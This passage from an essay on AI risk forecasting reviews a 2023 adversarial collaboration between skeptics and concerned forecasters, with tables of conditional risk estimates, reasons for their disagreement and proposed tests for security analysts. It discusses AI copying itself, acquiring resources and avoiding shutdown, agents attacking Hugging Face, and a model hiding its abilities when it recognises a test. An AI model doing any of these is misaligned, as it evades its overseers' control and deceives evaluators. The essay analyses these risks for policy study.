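The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organization, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair they call Blake and Yael.

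| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance of such a finding at 15 percent and Yael put it at 31.5 percent, which the researchers combined into about 22 percent. With the possible outcomes weighted by those odds, the gap between the two would shrink by only about one point, or 5.35 percent on the researchers' logarithmic scale. They would move closer mainly if no alarming evidence appeared, because Yael would then worry less. Alarming evidence would move them further apart, because Yael would react more strongly than Blake.

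The skeptics could expect their estimates to change little without being stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can consistently expect at most a 10 percent chance of later putting it at 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already averages out to 0.1 percent. The median skeptic would have raised the estimate tenfold, to 1 percent, if METR found these abilities, but thought there was only a 1 percent chance that it would.

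The table gives each group's median answers for this question and four others.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Superforecasters' median estimate of AI extinction reaches 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
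| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The researchers think participants saw such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared. If alignment researchers had changed their minds, the concerned group would have been greatly reassured, but the median skeptic's view would have stayed the same.

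Some popular topics hardly affected estimates of the risk. The median member of each group would not have changed their estimate if US economic growth had averaged 4 percent a year, or if the US government had required tests before AI systems went into use. If world economic growth had exceeded 15 percent in a single year, ten participants would have become more worried, eight less, and four neither. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign of more dangerous systems to come. Evidence that AI was spreading fast would therefore weaken one skeptical argument but would not settle the disagreement about extinction.

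These answers are not very stable. In a ten-minute exercise, the concerned group's median risk estimate rose to 37 percent when its members assumed that AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. It fell to 17 percent when participants spent about an hour on nearly the same question.

### Why the two groups differ

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's best arguments fairly well. Near-term predictions also explained little of the gap, at least on the questions the participants tried.

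Long-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics' median date was 2450. The skeptics thought the last tasks left to humans would be hard to automate and that robots would take longer to develop than software. They also saw a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4 percent in the concerned group.

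The participants also considered a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one at 40 percent and the skeptics at 30 percent. They disagreed much more about timing, with the concerned group giving a 35 percent chance of such an outcome before 2100 and the skeptics 7.6 percent.

The concerned group gave a 32 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the skeptics gave 1 percent. The groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive, so RAND's point about how hard it is to reach the last survivors explains only part of the gap.

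These forecasts reflected different views of how the world changes. Skeptics expected change to be slow and distrusted long chains of reasoning, since extinction would require many things to go wrong. Concerned participants thought humanity would survive only if many things went right, and pointed out that humans' arrival had often driven less intelligent species to extinction. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

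A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* offered a simpler explanation, that people who predict a break with history need longer arguments, whatever their general outlook, because they have to explain why it will happen. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade forecasters with good records. Both points are reasonable, but only the 2030 questions will give some indication of which group reasons better about AI, and even those will provide little evidence about 2100.

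### What has happened since

In the companion study *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions, which they scored in a similar way. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an automated method to map the arguments of guests on a popular podcast, and likewise found that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they have different predictions and ideas of cause and effect, rather than different morals. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives more weight to knowledge of the subject, finding that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. This could be because studying AI safety reveals the danger, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

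Most of the 2023 questions run until 2030, but events have already made some answers clearer:

- METR's question remains open. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never copied themselves off OpenAI's computers.
- Another question asked whether a developer would disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 come close, though a pause may not count as disabling a system. The skeptics had thought this 5 percent likely and the concerned group 30 percent. The median skeptic would have raised the risk only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.
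- AI has probably solved new mathematical problems, depending on how strictly one reads the question. Neither group would have changed its estimate much. The skeptics had actually thought this more likely than the concerned group had, by 20 percent to 10.
- There has been no enforced international pause of six months. Companies chose the pauses of 2026 themselves.

The recent shift toward earlier AGI dates shows that evidence can change minds about timing, but the 2023 results suggest that it will change fewer about catastrophe.

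### Tests for the security debate

Security analysts rarely say what would change their minds, but many of their arguments imply a test. The table gives a proposed test for each side on three questions. The last column shows what people have said themselves and what is inferred here.

| Question | Should move a skeptic | Should move a concerned analyst | Source of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI spread slowly? | Large organizations rebuild most of their work around AI within two years and productivity jumps, or each generation of AI speeds up the next | By 2030 models are far better, but firms and armies adopt them no faster than in 2026 and AI research has stopped accelerating | Narayanan and Kapoor say recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. The rest is inferred |
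| Would AGI give a decisive advantage? | In repeated exercises, AI finds nearly all of a country's own hidden launchers and submarines despite decoys | One country keeps a large AI lead for years, but hidden weapons still escape its searches and new weapons take as long to build as before | Fearon says what a first strike would require, and Pimpale's argument depends on faster weapons development. Both tests are inferred |
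| Can AI become a threat on its own? | Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory | Thorough tests of much stronger models find no such ability by the end of 2030 | Participants in the 2023 project said how they would respond to both results. Applying them to security analysts is inferred |

Slow diffusion is the easiest claim to test, because governments already collect figures on adoption and productivity. But productivity figures arrive late, and an AI company could speed up its own research long before those figures changed.

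The public would probably never see the results of a search for hidden submarines, since any country that could find them would want to keep that secret. Exercises cannot reproduce a whole nuclear attack, which is one of Fearon's main reasons for doubting a first strike. Outsiders could instead watch whether nuclear powers began sending more submarines to sea or preparing to launch at the first warning, though such changes would show only what governments feared, and those fears might be mistaken.

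A concerned analyst might also distrust a reassuring test of autonomous AI, because a model that recognizes a test could hide what it can do, and evaluators might miss an ability that appears only when thousands of agents work together. Skeptics can fairly ask which result would reassure that analyst, because either side's view is hard to examine if no possible test could change it.

### Policies that do not have to wait

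One skeptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity should get the same response as a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high. Several measures appeal to skeptics and concerned analysts for different reasons.

| Measure | Why a skeptic may want it | Why a concerned analyst may want it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | To learn whether a system is reliable enough to use | To find dangerous abilities before release |
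| Better security at AI companies | To keep China from stealing American work | To contain agents and keep dangerous models from criminals |
| More AI expertise in government | To buy and use ordinary AI well | To recognize a crisis and respond in time |

Horowitz and Kahn call AGI a delusion in their title, but they write that none of the steps in their program for faster AI adoption "means U.S. officials should abandon thinking about AGI." The program also includes support for university research on AI safety.

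Even measures that both sides support become controversial in the details. A hawk, for instance, may accept voluntary testing but reject an auditor who can stop a release.

Evidence could narrow some of the remaining disputes, such as the one between Kreps and Brundage over whether a faster race would be safer. The introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues suggests that the answer depends on whether competition makes companies careless, as Brundage argues, and whether it makes rivals less open with one another. Researchers could track both by measuring how long companies test their models and how much they disclose as rivals catch up.

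Other disputes would remain even if both sides agreed on the facts. Suppose two analysts agree that a slowdown would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 5 to 4 percent but raise the chance of a lasting Chinese lead from 20 to 25 percent. The slowdown is worthwhile only if losing control would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. If one analyst thinks it would be a hundred times as bad and the other thinks the two are about equally bad, the first will support the slowdown and the second will oppose it. People disagree for similar reasons about chip exports and threats to sabotage a rival's data centers, because each policy reduces one danger but increases another.
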